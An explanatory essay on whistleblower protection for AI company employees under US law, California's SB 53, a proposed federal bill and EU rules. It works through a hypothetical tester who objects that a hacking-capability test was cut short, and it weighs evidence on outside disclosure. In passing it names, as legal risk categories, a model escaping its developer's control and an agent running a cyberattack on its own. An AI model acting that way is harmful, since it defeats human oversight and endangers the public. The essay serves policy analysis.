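The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees, although it has such laws for workers in aviation, nuclear power and mining. Wilson and colleagues explain that 44 states forbid some dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have required employees to identify a specific law that the employer broke. New York's protections also cover serious dangers to public health or safety. Securities law protects people who report that a company misled investors, and more of it will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they list their shares. In July 2024, OpenAI employees used securities law to complain that their contracts discouraged reports to the authorities.

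California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state commissioned, had recommended whistleblower protection as a way to make companies more transparent. The table compares SB 53 with a bill before the US Congress and European Union rules.

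| | California's SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff |
| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could allow theft, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the AI Act |
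| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | Federal agencies, Congress, or people in the company who can act | The company, the authorities, or in limited cases the public |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A programmer who sees an agent misbehave isn't protected as a whistleblower unless managing such risks is part of the job. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

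The law also requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on the investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every three months, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. These duties are firmer than most of what companies had promised voluntarily, but still too slow for Ruth's launch.

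In a California lawsuit, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. This puts the hardest part of the retaliation test on the employer, which has the records. From 2027, the state attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employee reports every year, which should be the first official figures.

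The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people in every state. It would let an employee sue in federal court if the Department of Labor had not ruled within 180 days. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

In Europe, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. Firms with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but a worker can also go straight to the authorities. The EU's AI Office has had a secure reporting tool since November 2025. Going public is protected if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the worker reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A tester in San Francisco could also send the AI Office a report, but probably couldn't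 use European law to fight a dismissal in California.

### A worrying release that breaks no law

Suppose Ruth works in San Francisco, and her company's published safety framework says that staff will test each model's hacking ability before release. Staff ran the test, and the company published the score accurately and mentioned the time limit in an appendix. The company kept its promise and told the truth, so it has not broken SB 53.

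Ruth sends her note to the attorney general anyway, and the company dismisses her. Her job makes her a covered employee under SB 53, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the agent poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Her objection is that nobody knows whether it does, so she would probably lose unless the shortened attempts already look alarming. The same condition applies to the note she first sent the director inside the company, so SB 53 might not protect that either.

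Small changes to the story would give a different result:

| Change to the story | Does SB 53 protect a report to the attorney general? |
|---|---|
| None | Probably not |
| The company says publicly that every attempt ran to completion | Yes, because it made a false statement about the risk |
| A rerun suggests the agent could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack by itself | Yes, because the danger is now specific |
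| The same rerun, but a programmer with no safety role reports it | No |

SB 53 wouldn't protect Ruth if she went to a journalist or a third-party evaluator in any of these versions. The programmer could use an older California law that protects any employee who reports a violation, but in the last row the company hasn't committed one.

The federal bill would remove the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds and cover the programmer, but Ruth's report would still have to concern a substantial and specific danger. European law might help her more because it regulates the testing itself. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. If Ruth worked in Dublin and reasonably believed that a test with a third of its attempts cut off fell below this standard, she could report a suspected breach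 without proving that the agent was dangerous.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the more precise a framework is, the more breaches staff can report. If Ruth's company had promised to let every attempt run for at least two hours, her complaint would be protected. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by promising less. Wilson and colleagues' proposal that the law cover broken public commitments has the same weakness.

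### Does going outside work?

AIWI has collected 22 cases of people who raised concerns about AI and technology companies, six of them named and 16 anonymous. AIWI reports that all six named cases had some impact on the company. In one, Jack Poulson's resignation contributed to Google's decision to end a censored search engine for China. In another, Shane Jones complained about a Microsoft image generator. Microsoft changed some safety features but kept the product on sale, and Jones kept his job.

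The 100% figure is weak evidence of the chances of success. AIWI chose the cases from more than 70, did not ask the companies for comment, and counted greater public scrutiny as an impact. A case can hardly become famous without public scrutiny. Suppose 100 people take concerns outside their companies and 20 of them change something. If 10 of those 20 become well known, but only 2 of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 12 well-known cases (83%) are successes, while the true success rate is 20%.

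Some of the claimed effects are also doubtful. AIWI says that Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. She may have strengthened both, but the European Commission had proposed the EU law in 2020, and the British government had published a draft of its law months before she went public. AIWI also credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, but says later in the same article that the direct link is unknown.

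Whistleblowers can suffer heavy personal losses even when their reports lead to change. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and AIWI says his reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work in March 2026. Three of the six named whistleblowers founded organisations.

Ruth would find little evidence here that an objection can delay a release. Google's search engine is the only product in the named cases that a company dropped before release, and Poulson objected to its purpose, not its readiness. In an anonymous case closer to hers, insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. AIWI does not show that the disclosure delayed a release.

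Research on other industries uses broader samples. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than either the financial regulator or the auditors did. But in 82% of the cases where the employee was named, they reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies facing whistleblowing allegations were less likely to misreport their finances for at least two years afterwards.

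Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus (1998) compared people whose employers had fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had gone outside the organisation were more effective at changing it, but suffered more extensive retaliation. They also tended to have stronger evidence, which may explain part of their success. All three studies concern misconduct, where an investigator can check the records against the law. A regulator that received Ruth's note would have to judge a technical dispute, and might not have anyone who could do that in six days.

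Legal protection can also be slow. American aviation workers have had their own whistleblower law since 2000, and Wilson and colleagues approve of the workers' right to refuse work they reasonably believe breaks safety rules. But when John Barnett, a Boeing quality manager, complained of retaliation, the investigation took nearly four years, and he waited another three to testify. He died in 2024, before he had finished giving evidence. Wilson and colleagues add that several Boeing whistleblowers didn't know about one another, which made each of them easier to dismiss. A regulator that received all their reports could have connected them.

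### Objections to going outside

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a whistleblower can often describe a test's result without explaining how the model works, and that federal law already allows people to give trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer. This reply applies well to Ruth's main claim, that the software cut off a third of the attempts, but less well to the logs, because a reader might learn from them how to make the agent attack a real system. She could reasonably give the logs to a government expert, but not to a newspaper.

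Whistleblowers may also know only some of the facts. Ruth, for example, may not know that the director has limited the release to 50 customers until the rerun finishes. A regulator can ask the company for the missing facts before acting. A newspaper can ask too, but the company may refuse to discuss an unreleased product. Readers would then have only Ruth's account, which could mislead them even if it is accurate.

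Publicity can also make people less willing to change their minds. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people who had committed to a judgement, even about the length of a line, were less likely to change it when others disagreed. An executive who has told reporters that the agent is safe will find it harder to order a rerun than one who has told only Ruth.

But publicity can make a company act quickly, as it did with OpenAI's exit terms. The demand to drop them was easy to understand and to meet, and reporters had the documents. Ruth's demand would take a page to explain and nine days to meet, so she would probably do better going to a regulator that has technical staff and the power to ask for the logs.
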